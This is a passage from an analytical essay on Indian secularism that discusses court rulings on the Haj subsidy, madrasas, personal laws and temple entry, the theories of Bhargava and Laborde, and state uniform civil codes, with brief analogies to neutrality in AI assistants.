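The judges checked only that the state engaged with several faiths, which is a weaker test than equidistance. They did not compare the amounts, which would have been difficult to do properly. Jaffrelot puts the cost of the 2001 Kumbh Mela at 1.2 billion rupees, but a government has to provide police, doctors and clean water for any crowd of that size, while it does not have to subsidise air tickets. The judges would also have had to choose between equal sums per faith, per believer and per pilgrim.

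In May 2012 two other judges ordered the government to phase out the Haj subsidy within ten years, though they did not hold it unconstitutional. According to The National's *Muslim support for end of subsidies for India's Haj pilgrims*, they found that the subsidy went against Islamic principles and that pilgrims no longer benefited from it. Justice Aftab Alam cited the Quran, which requires the journey only of people who can afford it. On whether pilgrims benefited, Rohit De, in a comment on Law and Other Things' *Update on the Haj case*, passed on the argument that the money was really a way of keeping Air India competitive. If so, the state was spending much less on Islam than the accounts suggested.

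Muslim leaders praised the order. One reader of *Law and Other Things*, a legal blog, was less happy that the reasoning relied so heavily on a judge's interpretation of scripture.

The government stopped the subsidy in January 2018, four years early, and promised to spend the money on educating Muslim girls and women. The minister for minority affairs described this as empowering minorities "with dignity and without appeasement" (The National, *India scraps British-era subsidies for Haj pilgrims*). The Wire pointed out that the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) had long called the subsidy appeasement of Muslims but did not oppose state spending on Hindu religious events.

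That combination is hard to defend as equal treatment. In 2011 the state justified the Haj subsidy by pointing to what it spent on Hindus and Sikhs. By the same reasoning, a government that pays for Hindu pilgrimages but no longer pays Muslim fares needs some other reason for the difference. The promised spending on girls' education may be a better use of the money, but it supports Muslims' welfare, not their religion.

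### Teaching a faith and teaching about it

In 1948 Maitra asked whether explaining the Upanishads to students would count as religious instruction. Another member wanted Ambedkar's definition of the term written into the constitution, but Ambedkar preferred to leave the question to the courts. In 1971 the Supreme Court defined religious instruction as inculcating the tenets, rituals, observances, ceremonies and modes of worship of a particular sect. The Court distinguished this from an academic study of Guru Nanak, the founder of Sikhism, which a state institution could offer.

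A teacher in a wholly state-funded school may teach that Muslims pray five times a day and explain what they believe about prayer, but may not lead the class in praying. The difference is partly whether the teacher asks pupils to believe or do something. This distinction is harder to apply to a morning assembly where everyone recites a Sanskrit verse that the head teacher finds beautiful.

The Court returned to the distinction when petitioners argued that a new national curriculum breached secularism by bringing the study of religions into state schools. Dharmadhikari (2002), in *Ms. Aruna Roy and Ors. Vs. Union of India and Ors*, agreed with the other judges that it did not. He argued that children have to live among people of other faiths and that a ban on studying religions would keep them from understanding their neighbours or themselves. He thought complete neutrality and "apathy" towards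 religious teaching in state schools had failed to reduce intolerance. He added, with a pun, that Indians had misread *sarva dharma samabhava*, equal respect, as *sarva dharma sam-abhava*, the negation of all religions.

Dharmadhikari described a "very thin dividing line" between religious instruction and the study of religion, and warned that whoever was in power might teach their own faith and call it religious education. He wanted teachers to be constantly vigilant but left the choice of textbooks to educationists. He also quoted Gandhi's rule that students should learn about a religion from writers who believe in it, not from its hostile critics.

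Dharmadhikari's own proposal shows how easily teaching about religion can become endorsing a religious view. He wanted children to learn "religious pluralism", in which the great faiths embody different awarenesses of one ultimate reality, and he hoped each tradition would moderate its claim to be uniquely true. Many Hindus would accept this, and he supported it with a line from the Rig Veda. But a Christian who believes that nobody reaches the Father except through Jesus does not, as his own survey of exclusive beliefs makes clear. A teacher who tells that Christian's child that all religions lead to the same truth is taking a side on a contested value question, however respectfully, and an AI assistant that told its users the same thing would be too. The proposal would have stayed neutral if it had described the pluralist view alongside the exclusive ones.

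### What judges have meant by "secular"

On 6 December 1992 a crowd of Hindu activists demolished a sixteenth-century mosque at Ayodhya, in Uttar Pradesh, on a site they believed to be the birthplace of the god Rama. Uttar Pradesh's BJP government resigned, and the central government dismissed the BJP governments of three other states. In *S.R. Bommai and Ors. v. Union of India and Ors* (1994), nine judges of the Supreme Court of India upheld those three dismissals and confirmed that secularism belongs to the constitution's basic structure, which Parliament cannot destroy even by amendment.

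In the passages Chandrachud quotes from their opinions, the judges described secularism in different terms. Justice K. Ramaswamy wrote that the state is neither for nor against any particular religion and "stands aloof". Justice B. P. Jeevan Reddy wrote that secularism is more than passive tolerance and called it a "positive concept of equal treatment of all religions".

Ramaswamy and Jeevan Reddy both combine abstention with participation, though Ramaswamy seems to emphasize abstention and Jeevan Reddy even-handed participation. Ramaswamy added that the state gives all religions equal protection and acts on their secular side, so the state he describes could stay aloof from religion and still inspect a temple's accounts. Jeevan Reddy wrote in the same paragraph that a citizen's faith is "immaterial" to the state, which should leave it out of consideration altogether. A state that followed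 this strictly could not have run a subsidy for Muslim pilgrims, because it would have had to ask who was a Muslim.

The judges in *Bommai* did not have to choose between an aloof state and an even-handed one. That choice matters only when a state wants to help religions, and *Bommai* was about a state harming one. The central government's lawyers argued that ministers in the three states had helped send volunteers to Ayodhya and had welcomed them home as heroes. A government that helps to destroy a mosque is neither aloof nor even-handed.

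Twenty years earlier, in 1974, Justices K. K. Mathew and Y. V. Chandrachud had doubted whether the word "secular" suited India. They wrote that the constitution had not built a "rigid wall of separation", and that India was secular only in a qualified sense. Parliament did not add the word to the preamble until 1976, when the Forty-second Amendment inserted it along with "socialist", the same combination that had deterred the Constituent Assembly.

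Parliament did so during the Emergency, when Indira Gandhi's government suspended many civil liberties, and after the normal term of the lower house had run out. Petitioners later challenged both words. Two Supreme Court judges dismissed the challenge in *Dr Balram Singh and Others Versus Union of India and Another* (2024), mainly because Parliament's power to amend the constitution extends to the preamble. They added that India had developed its own interpretation of secularism, in which the state "neither supports any religion nor penalizes the profession and practice of any faith".

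Taken literally, the first half of that sentence would rule out Article 290A, grants to religious schools and most of what this section has described. The judges probably meant that the state supports no religion in particular, since they also cited a precedent that equates secularism with treating people of all faiths equally. That makes their order weak authority for the view that India practises abstention. The order is also short, at seven pages, and the judges saw no need for a detailed discussion.

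In 1978, after Indira Gandhi lost power, Parliament considered an amendment bill that would have defined a secular republic as one that upholds equal respect for all religions. This would have written *sarva dharma samabhava* into the constitution. The upper house did not accept the definition, and the constitution still doesn't contain one.

### The madrasa case

The missing definition had practical consequences in *Anjum Kadari*, which the Supreme Court decided on 5 November 2024, twenty days before *Balram Singh*. The case concerned madrasas, or Islamic schools, in Uttar Pradesh, which has about 13,000 of them with more than 1.2 million students. The state funds only 560 madrasas, with 192,317 students. It budgets about 11 billion rupees a year for their staff, or roughly 57,000 rupees per student. Students at the funded schools also get books and midday meals.

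Besides giving money, the state regulates religious education. The Uttar Pradesh Board of Madarsa Education Act of 2004 (the Madarsa Act) set up a board to recognise madrasas, prescribe courses and textbooks, set standards for teachers and buildings, hold examinations and award certificates. Most of the board's members are officials, legislators and government nominees. It includes seats for Sunni and Shia Muslims and one for the national body that writes school textbooks. The government can give the board binding orders. In 2018 the board decided to base mathematics, science, English, Hindi and social science on the national textbooks. The curriculum also includes Islamic theology, Arabic and Persian.

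The case began when a part-time madrasa teacher petitioned for a permanent post and equal pay. The judge who heard his petition in 2019 asked instead whether a secular state could have such a board, and why it reserved places for members of one religion. An advocate later challenged the Act directly. On 22 March 2024 the High Court at Allahabad struck down the whole Act. The judges held that its purpose violated secularism, that it breached the rights to equality and education, and that it conflicted with national law on university degrees. They told the government to find places for madrasa students in ordinary schools.

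Lawyers who defended this ruling in the Supreme Court said it would only end state recognition of religious instruction, since Article 30 would still protect the madrasas. But within two weeks of the High Court's judgment, the Uttar Pradesh government had already ordered the closure of madrasas whose facilities were too poor for recognition by an ordinary school board. It withdrew the order after the Supreme Court suspended the judgment. Ending the board would have looked like abstention, but it would have closed some schools and put others under different officials.

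Chief Justice Chandrachud, writing for a bench of three, first addressed the charge that the Act violated secularism. He held that judges may use the basic structure to test constitutional amendments, but can strike down an ordinary law only if it breaches a provision of the constitution or lies outside the legislature's powers. He reasoned that concepts such as democracy, federalism and secularism are undefined, so striking down laws in their name would make the law unpredictable. Anyone who says that a law is not secular therefore has to name the article it breaks. This requirement is sensible where judges disagree as much as they did in *Bommai*, and a similar one would improve many complaints about biased AI assistants.

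The articles did not help the Act's opponents much. Article 28 bans religious instruction only in schools that the state funds entirely. It requires consent for such instruction in aided and recognised schools, which implies that they may offer it. Chandrachud accepted that madrasas give religious instruction as well as education about religion, but held that they are still places of education, which the state may regulate. He did not examine whether any of the 560 funded madrasas got all their money from the state. Religious instruction in such a madrasa would be unlawful, but the Act would survive.

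Chandrachud then connected positive secularism with substantive equality. Unlike formal equality, which means treating everyone the same, substantive equality means that people can take part in society on equal terms, and it may require extra help for those who start behind. He held that positive secularism lets the state "treat some persons differently to treat all persons equally", and obliges it to bring minority schools up to the level of secular ones while letting them keep their character. The Madarsa Act did this by setting standards and offering certificates that students could use to continue studying or find work.

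Madhavi Divan, one of the lawyers on the other side, thought the Act did the opposite by creating two classes of children, one with a mainstream education and one whose schooling closed off most professions. Some facts in the judgment support her. The state did not accept the board's two higher qualifications as equivalent to ordinary degrees, so madrasa students qualified only for jobs that required a school certificate, and mathematics and science had been optional in the senior classes. Chandrachud answered that the board and the government had ample power to raise standards. This is true, but it shows only that the Act could serve equality. The better argument for keeping the Act is that without a board, most of these students would have had the same lessons and no recognised certificate.

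One part of the Act was invalid, for reasons unrelated to religion. The board awarded two higher qualifications, Kamil at undergraduate level and Fazil at postgraduate level. Under the University Grants Commission Act, a national law, only universities and institutions authorised by Parliament may grant degrees, and a state cannot override Parliament on standards in higher education. The Court struck out the provisions on Kamil and Fazil but kept the rest, since the legislature would plainly have wanted a school board even without them. Chandrachud thought the High Court had been wrong to strike down the whole Act.

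One of the 2019 judge's questions was why Uttar Pradesh had put madrasas under its minority welfare department, when Jain, Sikh and Christian schools came under the education department like everyone else's. Chandrachud left this largely unanswered. He compared madrasas with secular schools and found that the Act narrowed the gap between them. A Sikh head teacher might compare madrasas with Sikh schools and ask what rule gives one minority its own board and not another.

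## When India treats religions unequally

The madrasa board is one of many Indian arrangements, some of them in the constitution, that treat one religion differently from the rest. All of these arrangements violate equidistance. The political theorist Rajeev Bhargava defends the constitutional ones under a different standard, principled distance, which lets the state treat religions unequally as long as it applies the same values in every case.

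### Articles aimed at Hinduism

Article 17 of India's constitution abolishes untouchability and makes it an offence to enforce any disability that arises from it. Article 25 protects the practice of religion, but its clause 2(b) lets the state pass laws for social reform. The clause also lets the state open public Hindu religious institutions to all classes of Hindus, but it doesn't mention mosques or churches.

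Bhargava (2006), in *The Distinctiveness of Indian Secularism*, concludes that a state is not abstaining from religion if it has to interfere in it, and is not equidistant from all religions if it has special powers over one. He adds that one can read these powers as undermining Hinduism or as promoting it. Both readings make sense, because reform takes authority away from priests, but a religion that stops excluding its poorest members may keep more of them.

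Some of the inequality follows from a general rule, and some comes from the drafters' wording. Article 17 bans untouchability without naming a religion. It would apply to a Christian who enforced the practice, but it affects Hindus most because untouchability was rooted in Hindu society. Article 25(2)(b), by contrast, names Hindus when it allows the state to open temples to all castes. A clause about any religious institution that excludes people by caste would have covered the same temples, along with Indian churches that seated low-caste converts separately.

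Bhargava explains the special attention to Hinduism partly by the religion's structure. Hinduism puts more weight on practice than on belief, and some of its practices denied people a life of dignity. It also has no church that could order a reform, so he thinks reform could hardly begin without help from a powerful outside institution such as the state. This goes too far, since he credits India in the same essay with a "venerable tradition of religious reform". A narrower and better argument for state intervention is that the reformers lacked the power to make an unwilling temple open its doors.

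### One rule, different results

In *Political Secularism*, Bhargava (2006) distinguishes three levels at which a state can be separate from religion: its ends, its institutions, and its laws and policies. He accepts separation at the first two levels, so a secular state does not exist to serve a religion's purposes, and its offices are distinct from those of any religious body. But in its laws and policies, the state may help a religion, hinder it or leave it alone, and it may help or hinder one religion more than another.

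The choice depends on which course better serves the aims of secularism, which include peace between communities, religious liberty and equal citizenship. Bhargava applies liberty and equality to groups as well as individuals, so a community's right to run its own schools counts alongside a person's right to reject the religion they were born into.

Bhargava wants the state to prevent domination between religions, as when a majority uses the government to impose its customs on everyone else, and domination within a religion, as when upper castes keep other Hindus out of a temple. He therefore thinks *sarva dharma samabhava*, or equal respect for all religions, is not enough. He points out that religious groups which sanction injustice to women can still hold a fruitful dialogue as equals, which would do nothing for the women.

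Bhargava borrows the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between equal treatment and treating people as equals. Dworkin's example is a parent with one dose of medicine and two sick children, one dying and the other merely uncomfortable. Tossing a coin for the dose would give the children equal treatment but not equal concern. Bhargava argues that, similarly, a state that wants social equality may have to interfere more in "caste-ridden Hinduism" than in Islam or Christianity.

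In the notation e_i = f(x_i), the rule f stays the same while the facts x_i differ. The table applies this notation to four cases that Bhargava discusses.

| Case | Danger | What the state does |
|---|---|---|
| Temples closed to low-caste Hindus | Domination within a religion | Interferes |
| Minority schools | Domination by the majority | Protects the schools and may fund them |
| Sikhs and compulsory helmets | A general law that burdens one faith more than others | May grant an exemption |
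| Separate electorates for Muslims | Communities that harden into rival political blocs | Refuses the special right |

The last case shows how much the rule depends on evidence. Under the British, Muslims had elected some of their representatives separately. Bhargava stresses that independent India abandoned this system because people believed separate electorates had sharpened communal differences, not because religion and politics must always stay apart. He thinks India could easily have kept the electorates if they had helped national life.

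Bhargava rules out one reason for unequal treatment, the truth of a religion. Even if God exists and one religion is true, Bhargava writes, this doesn't entitle that religion to force itself on others or justify the state in distributing liberties or resources unequally. The state can therefore apply principled distance without deciding which religion is right.

### Personal laws and the uniform civil code

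The hardest case for principled distance is family law. In most of India the rules on marriage, divorce and inheritance depend on a person's religion. In 1955 and 1956 Parliament rewrote the Hindu rules, banning polygamy, allowing divorce and improving daughters' rights to inherit. It largely left alone Muslim law, which allows a man up to four wives. Under Article 44 of the constitution, the state must "endeavour to secure" a uniform civil code for all citizens, but the article is a directive principle, which courts cannot enforce.

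Principled distance offers a reasonable defence of what Parliament did. A mostly Hindu legislature could reform Hindu law from within the religion, but Muslims who had stayed in India after Partition might have seen a similar reform of Muslim law as the majority taking over their religion. However, the restraint that protected Muslims from domination by Hindus also made it harder to protect Muslim women from domination by Muslim men, and it left Muslim wives with fewer rights against their husbands than Hindu wives had.

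Bhargava's account does not settle that conflict. He says that Indian secularism is committed to making religious personal laws fairer to women, but also that principled distance may let religions keep their own rules on divorce and inheritance. He writes that no general rule ranks these values, so the state has to balance them case by case. He regards this flexibility as a strength, though a Muslim woman whose husband is about to take a second wife may disagree.

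The argument for restraint may also have weakened since the 1950s. Outlook India's *Supreme Court Seeks Centre Response on Muslim Polygamy Ban Plea* (2026) reported in July that the Supreme Court had asked the government to respond to a petition from the activist Zakia Soman, who wants a ban on Muslim polygamy and a written code of personal law. Soman helped found a Muslim women's organisation, so the demand for reform doesn't come only from Hindus. But one petition cannot show what most Muslim women want.

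The BJP has long promised a uniform code, and it is now introducing one state by state. According to Outlook India's *Amit Shah’s UCC Push* (2026), four BJP-governed states had passed codes by mid-September, but only Uttarakhand was enforcing one. Shah, the home minister, wants all 21 states governed by the BJP and its allies to have a code before the general election due in 2029. India still has no national code. Hindustan Times' *After Uttarakhand, Gujarat and Assam UCC Bills cleared by President Murmu* (2026) reported on 3 October that the president had approved the codes of Gujarat and Assam, which both ban polygamy and give sons and daughters equal property rights.

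The Hitavada's *President's nod to Guj UCC* (2026) reports that under Gujarat's code, couples can still marry with Hindu, Muslim or Sikh rites, but they must register the marriage within 60 days and can divorce only under the code, whatever their personal law says. The code does not apply to Scheduled Tribes, the indigenous communities that the constitution lists for special protection, or to groups whose customary rights are protected under certain other constitutional provisions. At the start of October, the state government had not set a date for the code to take effect.

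Hindustan Times' *BJP's state-by-state push for UCC raises a key question* (2026) asks whether codes that exempt tribal communities and differ between states can be called uniform. The exemptions have not removed every worry. *West Bengal's UCC Push* (Dwivedi, 2026) reported in June that tribal communities feared West Bengal's planned code would weaken the protection of their customary laws.

### Who counts as a party

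A state has to decide which groups count as separate religions before it can treat them equally or unequally. Article 25 classifies Sikhs in two ways. One explanation attached to the article protects the carrying of the kirpan, a ceremonial blade, as part of the Sikh religion. Another defines "Hindus" in clause 2(b) to include Sikhs, Jains and Buddhists. This grouping applies only to the power to reform and open religious institutions, but Parliament used a similar one in the Hindu family laws of the 1950s.

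A state can be equidistant among the religions it recognises, but how it counts them can greatly change what each receives. Suppose a state divides 900,000 rupees equally among its religions. If it recognises Hindus, Muslims, Christians, Sikhs, Buddhists and Jains, each group gets 150,000. If it counts Sikhs, Buddhists and Jains as Hindus, there are three shares of 300,000. Muslims and Christians then get twice as much as before, while Sikhs have to share theirs with a community more than forty times their size.

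Grouping can also help the people it includes. The government's 1950 list of Scheduled Castes, the groups that upper castes had treated as untouchable, gave access to reserved government jobs and seats in legislatures. At first the list was almost entirely for Hindus. Parliament opened it fully to Sikhs in 1956 and to Buddhists in 1990, but not to Christians or Muslims. The usual justification is that Christianity and Islam do not recognise caste, but that doctrine does little for a Christian whose neighbours still treat her as untouchable. If the purpose is to repair the harm that caste does, the relevant fact is how other people treat her.

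The law governing the temple at Bodh Gaya, in the state of Bihar, has also treated Buddhists and Hindus unequally. According to tradition, the Buddha attained enlightenment there, but Hindu abbots had controlled the temple for centuries. The Bodh Gaya Temple Act of 1949 gave it a committee of four Buddhists and four Hindus, with the district magistrate as chairman. For decades the Act also required a Hindu chairman whenever the magistrate was not a Hindu.

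Having four seats each for Hindus and Buddhists on the Bodh Gaya temple committee looks like equidistance, and in 1949 it gave Buddhists a share of control they had not had before. Many Hindus also revere the Buddha as an incarnation of the god Vishnu, so they are not simply outsiders. But Buddhists who want full control can ask which major Hindu temple reserves half its committee for Buddhists. Hindus' reverence for the Buddha is a good reason to let them worship at the temple, but a weaker reason to let them manage it.

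Buddhists have challenged the Act in the Supreme Court. Jain (2026) reported on 11 August, in *Supreme Court To Hear Bodh Gaya Temple Act Challenge After Sabarimala Reference*, that the judges had postponed the case until after they rule in a larger dispute over women's entry to a Hindu temple, and had listed it for October.

### Not separate enough, or too foreign

The American political scientist Donald Smith judged India by a separationist standard in *India as a Secular State* (1963). Under this standard, individuals are free to follow a religion or none, the state treats them as citizens without regard to their religion, and the state and religious bodies leave each other alone. India did fairly well on the first two but often failed the third, because it opened temples by law and gave rights to religious communities.

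Bhargava keeps Smith's three relations but interprets them more broadly. On his reading, religious liberty can belong to groups, equal citizenship can require rights for minority communities, and separation can mean principled distance. This reply depends partly on definitions, and Smith could fairly say that a state that reforms temples is not separate from them in any ordinary sense. But Smith would still have to explain why separation matters more than letting low-caste Hindus into the temples, which is hard if equal citizenship is one reason to want a secular state.

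T. N. Madan, a sociologist, made nearly the opposite complaint in "Secularism in Its Place" (1987). He argued that secularism grew out of Christian history and assumes that people can confine religion to private life, which most South Asians neither do nor want to do. Ashis Nandy, a political psychologist, distinguished religion as faith, a varied way of life, from religion as ideology, which organises believers to compete for power. He thought the modern state encouraged religion as ideology and that Indians should look for tolerance in their own traditions instead.

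Bhargava grants that Western thinkers first developed a clear theory of secularism. But Western societies had become more or less religiously uniform before nationalism and democracy reached them, whereas India changed the idea of secularism as it built a democracy among several large faiths. He also denies that Indian secularism made religion private, since religious communities run their own schools, sometimes with public money. He points out that traditional tolerance still allows people to treat neighbours of another religion as inferior.

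This answers Madan better than it answers Nandy. If, as Nandy argues, officials and politicians turn faith into a contest for power, letting them decide when to help or hinder each religion gives them more to compete over. Bhargava can reply that relying on tolerance had already left low-caste Hindus waiting a very long time to be allowed into temples.

### The charge of pseudo-secularism

Hindu nationalists say that India favours its minorities and calls the result secularism. L. K. Advani, a BJP leader, popularised the word "pseudo-secularism" for this in the 1980s and 1990s. Their usual examples are that state governments supervise Hindu temples, that minority schools have special constitutional protection, and that Parliament reformed Hindu family law but not Muslim family law. The complaint became much more popular after 1986, when Parliament responded to Muslim protests over the Shah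 Bano case by changing the law on support for divorced Muslim women.

Bhargava defends unequal treatment by arguing that special help can give minorities what other groups routinely get "by virtue of their social dominance". This argument works quite well for schools. A Hindu child in most Indian towns will learn the festivals and stories of Hinduism from the neighbours, while a Parsi child, from India's small Zoroastrian community, may learn about her religion only at home or in a Parsi school. The argument doesn't work for polygamy, because allowing a Muslim man to take a second wife doesn't give him something that Hindu men already have.

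The nationalists' list is also selective. It leaves out the temple payments in Article 290A, the Scheduled Caste benefits that Christian converts cannot claim, and the rule that lets a Hindu joint family pay tax as a separate unit. That rule can lower the family's tax bill, and Muslims and Christians have no equivalent. These examples don't prove that India treats either Muslims or Hindus fairly overall. The complaint is still useful when nationalists ask why a particular difference exists, and defenders of Indian secularism have sometimes answered with a general appeal to diversity.

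### Laborde's objection

The political theorist Cécile Laborde presses that demand for reasons in *Minimal Secularism* (2021), an article about India. She objects that Bhargava presents principled distance as a description of what the Indian state does. A description can cover temple reform, minority schools and separate family laws, but judging which of the state's interventions are unprincipled requires a standard that does not come from Indian practice.

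Because religions always differ in some way, someone can find a rule f and a set of facts x_i that exactly reproduce any pattern of unequal treatment, however biased. If a government funds only Hindu pilgrimages, the rule might be to fund pilgrimages to rivers, or those of religions founded in India, and neither rule names a favoured faith. An AI company could similarly find a description that fits its assistant's past refusals and call it a policy. So the claim that a state follows one rule means very little until somebody says what the rule is and why the facts it relies on matter.

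Some of Bhargava's wording supports Laborde. He recommends principled distance because it "sits much better" with India's "own best practice", but picking out the best practice already requires a standard. He also says the state may have to interfere more in Hinduism if the aim is social equality, but more in Christianity and Islam if the aim is a religious liberty that values diversity. A government that wants to restrain one of these religions can therefore choose whichever value justifies doing so.

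The objection is less fair to Bhargava on clear cases. He writes that temples that bar menstruating women violate the women's religious rights, and that this "severely compromises the secular character of the Indian state". He condemns the violence against Muslims in Gujarat, and he requires the state's motives to be non-sectarian. Those are criticisms of India, which a pure description could not contain. But he lacks a way to decide cases in which his values conflict, and those include most of the cases that people argue about.

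Laborde's repair is minimal secularism. It does not measure how far a state keeps from religion, so it allows state aid to religious schools and even some forms of official religion. It asks three things of the state instead:

- **Public justification:** officials must defend laws with reasons that people outside a particular faith can understand and assess, even if they end up disagreeing.
- **Equal inclusion:** the state must not endorse a religious identity in a way that marks other citizens as inferior.
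- **Personal liberty:** the state must not force people to live by a religion's, or anyone else's, view of how to lead a good life.

Public justification is stricter than Bhargava's position. Bhargava says citizens may support a coercive law for purely religious reasons if the law is compatible with freedom or equality. Laborde would require the officials who pass such a law to offer a reason that doesn't depend on the religion.

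### Trying the standard on Gujarat's code

Gujarat's ban on bigamy has a good public justification. A husband who can take a second wife has a power over his first that she does not have over him. A Muslim who believes that God permits the practice may reject this argument, but can understand it without adopting another religion. The argument that India is a Hindu country and should have Hindu marriages would fail as a public justification.

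The tribal exemption is harder to justify. If the purpose is to protect wives, tribal wives need protection too. If the state exempts tribes because they are vulnerable minorities with their own customs, many Muslims would describe themselves the same way. Gujarat can answer that the constitution gives tribal custom special protection, which may settle the legal question but doesn't explain why a Muslim's custom should count for less. The code also sets different minimum ages for marriage, 21 for men and 18 for women, although its supporters defend it as equality between the sexes.

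The evidence on equal inclusion is mixed. The code lists the Muslim *nikah* beside Hindu and Sikh ceremonies as a valid way to marry, but the politics around it have been less even-handed. When Gujarat's deputy chief minister, Harsh Sanghavi, introduced a separate change to marriage registration in February, he threatened any "Salim" who posed as "Suresh" to trap innocent girls. In the opinion piece *The Central Government Is Set To Implement The Uniform Civil Code*, Sehgal found no independent support for Sanghavi's claims about suspicious Muslim marriage certificates. Sanghavi was not speaking about the code, so his words are weak evidence of its purpose, but Muslims in Gujarat could reasonably consider them when deciding how far to trust the officials who will run it.

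The code does worst on personal liberty, for reasons that have little to do with Muslims. Uttarakhand's law requires unmarried couples who live together to register within a month. Those who don't face up to three months in prison, a fine of up to 10,000 rupees, or both. Sehgal reports that 68 people had registered such relationships, while couples had registered 470,000 marriages in the past year alone, which suggests that most unmarried couples are avoiding the register. Gujarat's code also regulates these relationships, and Sehgal calls it almost a copy of Uttarakhand's.

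The registration rule applies to Hindus, Muslims and atheists alike, so it satisfies equidistance. It is still objectionable under minimal secularism, because the state is using the threat of prison to supervise how adults live together. Helping a deserted partner claim support is a legitimate aim that a defender could cite for registration, but the state could offer that protection without making it a crime not to register.

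Laborde's standard is therefore more useful than a simple choice for or against a uniform code. It supports Gujarat's rule on bigamy, requires a better reason for the tribal exemption and rules out compulsory registration backed by prison. But it doesn't settle whether a single code is better than separate religious laws that a state has reformed to protect women. Reasonable people will also disagree about which arguments outsiders can assess, and about when a state's treatment of a religion marks its members as inferior.

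### What would separate principle from favouritism

A state that treats religions unequally on principle should be able to give its reason before it knows which religion will benefit, and should apply the same reason if the religions are swapped. Article 25(2)(b) allows laws that open public Hindu temples to Hindus of every caste. People who support it ought to accept a similar law for any mosque or church that excludes worshippers by caste. If they would, the clause is too narrow and should be extended. Otherwise, they probably want to control Hinduism more than they want to end caste exclusion.

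Testing a rule by swapping the parties doesn't catch every bias. The rule that favours religions founded in India applies to anyone, and a supporter could sincerely promise to follow it whoever gained. It is still flawed, because where a religion began has nothing to do with whether its members are free or equal. The facts a rule relies on have to be relevant to the state's stated purpose, and the people it disadvantages need a way to challenge those facts, such as in court.

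The unequal treatment should also end when the reason for it no longer holds. Muslims' fear of the majority was a strong argument for leaving their family law unchanged in 1955. It may still be a good argument where politicians threaten them. But a government that relies on this argument today should say what would have to change before Muslim women could have the rights that Hindu women gained seventy years ago.

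## Who decides what a religion teaches

A government that funds religions, opens their temples and reforms their customs has to know what those religions require. Article 25 of India's constitution protects the practice of religion, so someone, usually a judge, must decide whether a particular custom counts as religious practice. The Supreme Court had been interpreting religious teachings since the 1950s, long before its judges cited the Quran against the Haj subsidy in 2012.

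### The essential practices test

In 1951 a Madras law gave officials wide powers over Hindu temples and monasteries. The head of the Shirur Mutt, a monastery in Udupi, challenged it, and the Supreme Court decided the case in 1954. Justice B. K. Mukherjea wrote that the constitution protects religious acts as well as beliefs, and that judges should determine what is essential to a religion primarily from its own doctrines. If a sect teaches that priests must offer food to an idol at set hours, the offering is a religious act, even though it costs money and employs people. Officials could control how much a temple spent on the food but could not abolish the offering.

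Mukherjea used "essential" mainly to separate religion from business. Later judges used it to separate important religious practices from minor ones, so a believer could lose even when everyone agreed that the custom was religious. In 1958 Muslim butchers challenged bans on killing cows, partly because Muslims sacrifice animals at the festival of Bakr-Id. The judges read in a manual of Islamic law that one person may sacrifice a goat, or seven people may share a cow or a camel. They concluded that sacrificing a cow was optional, so the constitution did not protect it. They admitted that a family of seven might be able to afford one cow but not seven goats, but they considered this an economic reason rather than a religious one.

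Justice P. B. Gajendragadkar went further in 1961, in a case about a Sufi shrine at Ajmer. He wrote that some religious practices spring from superstition and are "extraneous and unessential accretions to religion itself". Five years later he took the same approach to the Satsangis, followers of the Hindu teacher Swaminarayan, who wanted to keep formerly untouchable castes out of their temples. They argued that the temple-entry law did not apply to their temples because Satsangis were not Hindus. Gajendragadkar held that they were Hindus and blamed their claim on superstition, ignorance and a misunderstanding of Hinduism's true teachings. The ruling helped the excluded castes, and the Court had to decide whether the temples were Hindu, but it could have done so without telling a sect that it had misunderstood its own faith.

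The test also denies protection to practices that a religion adopts after its founding. Ananda Marga, a movement that began in 1955, adopted a public dance with skulls and knives in 1966. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that the dance was too recent to be essential. The founder then wrote it into the movement's book of conduct, but in 2004 two of three judges still refused to protect it, because they thought a practice had to date from a religion's founding to be essential. The police could have objected to the knives without deciding what was essential to Ananda Marga.

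The case law now amounts to three questions:

1. Is the claim religious, or is it about property, wages or some other worldly matter?
2. Is the practice essential, so that the religion would be fundamentally different without it?
3. Does the practice stay within constitutional limits, such as public order, health, morality and other people's rights?

The order of the questions matters because a practice judged inessential to a religion loses protection before the state has to justify restricting it. In March 2022 the High Court of Karnataka upheld a ban on headscarves in classrooms, mainly because it found that Islam does not require them. A schoolgirl who wore one out of conviction therefore had to show that Islam required it before the court would properly consider whether it harmed anyone. The two Supreme Court judges who heard the appeal disagreed, and one of them, Sudhanshu Dhulia, thought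 the High Court should not have asked whether the practice was essential.

### Shah Bano

Mohammed Ahmed Khan, a lawyer in Indore, married Shah Bano in 1932, made her leave their home in 1975 and divorced her in 1978. She claimed support under the criminal procedure code, which requires a man who can afford it to support a wife who cannot support herself, even after a divorce. A High Court set the amount at 179.20 rupees a month. Khan appealed, arguing that Muslim law required him to support her only during *iddat*, a waiting period of about three months, and that he had already paid that support and her dower.

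Five Supreme Court judges ruled against Khan in April 1985. Chief Justice Y. V. Chandrachud held that the code applied to people of every religion and overrode religious law wherever the two conflicted. That nearly decided the case, though the judges also had to consider whether the dower counted as a payment for the divorce. Chandrachud also argued that there was no conflict, because two verses of the Quran oblige a man to provide for a wife he has divorced. The All India Muslim Personal Law Board, a body of clerics and lay leaders, had argued that the relevant verse addressed only the especially pious, an argument he dismissed as a "shuffling plea".

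Many Muslims were angry that judges, none of them Muslim, had told them what the Quran meant. The judgment also called for a uniform civil code, which made the interpretation look like a step towards abolishing Muslim family law. In 1986 Parliament passed an act that requires a husband to make a "reasonable and fair provision" for his former wife within the *iddat* period. If she still needs help afterwards, she must turn to her relatives and then to a Muslim charitable board.

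The Supreme Court upheld the act in 2001 but held that the provision a husband makes within those three months must also cover his former wife's future needs. In 2024 it added that divorced Muslim women may also use the ordinary code. The judges restored most of what women had seemed to lose, largely by interpreting a statute, and met much less protest. Chandrachud's reading of the Quran may well have been right, and some Muslim scholars share it, but that gave him no authority among believers who disagreed.

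### Sabarimala

The Sabarimala temple in Kerala is dedicated to the god Ayyappa, whom devotees regard as celibate, and it used to exclude women of menstruating age, taken as 10 to 50. In September 2018 five judges voted four to one to lift the ban (Mohanty 2026, *Sabarimala case*). Chief Justice Dipak Misra held that Ayyappa's devotees were not a separate denomination with its own rights, and that Hinduism would not change if women entered. The ban had not been absolute in practice. A Kerala court found in 1991 that some women used to visit for the ceremony at which a baby first eats rice.

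Justice D. Y. Chandrachud agreed with the result and compared excluding women over menstruation to untouchability. He was uneasy about judges deciding theology and suggested they ask instead whether a practice excludes people in a way that denies their dignity. This would move the argument from the second question to the third.

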